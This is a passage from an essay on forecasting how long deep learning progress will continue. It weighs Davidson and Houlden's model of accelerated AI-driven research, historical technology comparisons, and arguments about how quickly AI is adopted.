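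They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of progress would happen within one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would. If progress sped up this much, estimates in calendar years would be too long. At five times the recent pace, 6 to 16 years' worth of progress would take about one to three years.

The steady decline in r is a guess about how progress will end, and it fits the historical record poorly, because past progress mostly came in steps, with long stalls inside a single paradigm. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they do not model deep learning stalling soon after AI takes over the research, or AI discovering a radically different approach. In their equations, a stall would be a sudden fall in r to near zero while the ceiling was still far away. A new paradigm could raise r again by making easy improvements available, and could also raise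 the ceiling.

Their ceiling is also not specific to deep learning. Human brains learn with far less computation, but this doesn't show that deep learning can. Reaching even human efficiency might require one or more new paradigms, and the smooth curve leaves out the delays these would involve. AI researchers might shorten those delays by testing more ideas, but in the model they have no more computing power for experiments than before.

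### Whether any past technology is a fair comparison

All the historical estimates assume that AI resembles earlier technologies. One objection is that an analyst can always find a pattern in hindsight. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* criticizes people who choose the period and the metric to suit a story. Another commenter, on Astral Codex Ten, argues that some choice of metric, group and period will always produce a roughly straight line.

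Estimates of how much longer deep learning will last depend on what it is compared with. By the standard of earlier AI methods, which supposedly dominated for ten years each, it is overdue to end. Heninger's performance records suggest roughly even odds that it will last another decade. It is young compared with the integrated circuit, which is still improving after more than half a century. Each comparison is defensible, so a precise date based on any one of them deserves little trust. But a forecaster who rejects them all still has to assume that a trend will continue or change, with only 14 years of data from one paradigm to go on.

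Analysts also sometimes use the wrong kind of duration. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* points out that new technologies took decades or centuries to completely replace old ones, and infers that AI's economic effects will arrive more slowly than most people in the field expect. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a similar view from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society over decades. Both arguments concern how quickly people adopt AI and reorganise their work around it. Even if both are right, AI could improve quickly for 30 years, or stop improving in 2030 and keep spreading for decades.

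The most serious objection to applying these durations to deep learning is that no earlier technology could do its own research. The history of lighting, for example, can't show how long a paradigm lasts when the technology can design its own improvements. Computers are a partial precedent. Engineers have long used them to design new chips, yet chip companies still needed ever more researchers to keep up with Moore's law. But human engineers still chose the problems and judged the results. If AI took over that work as well, research effort would depend on the supply of chips, and forecasters could no longer assume it would grow at anything like its past rate.
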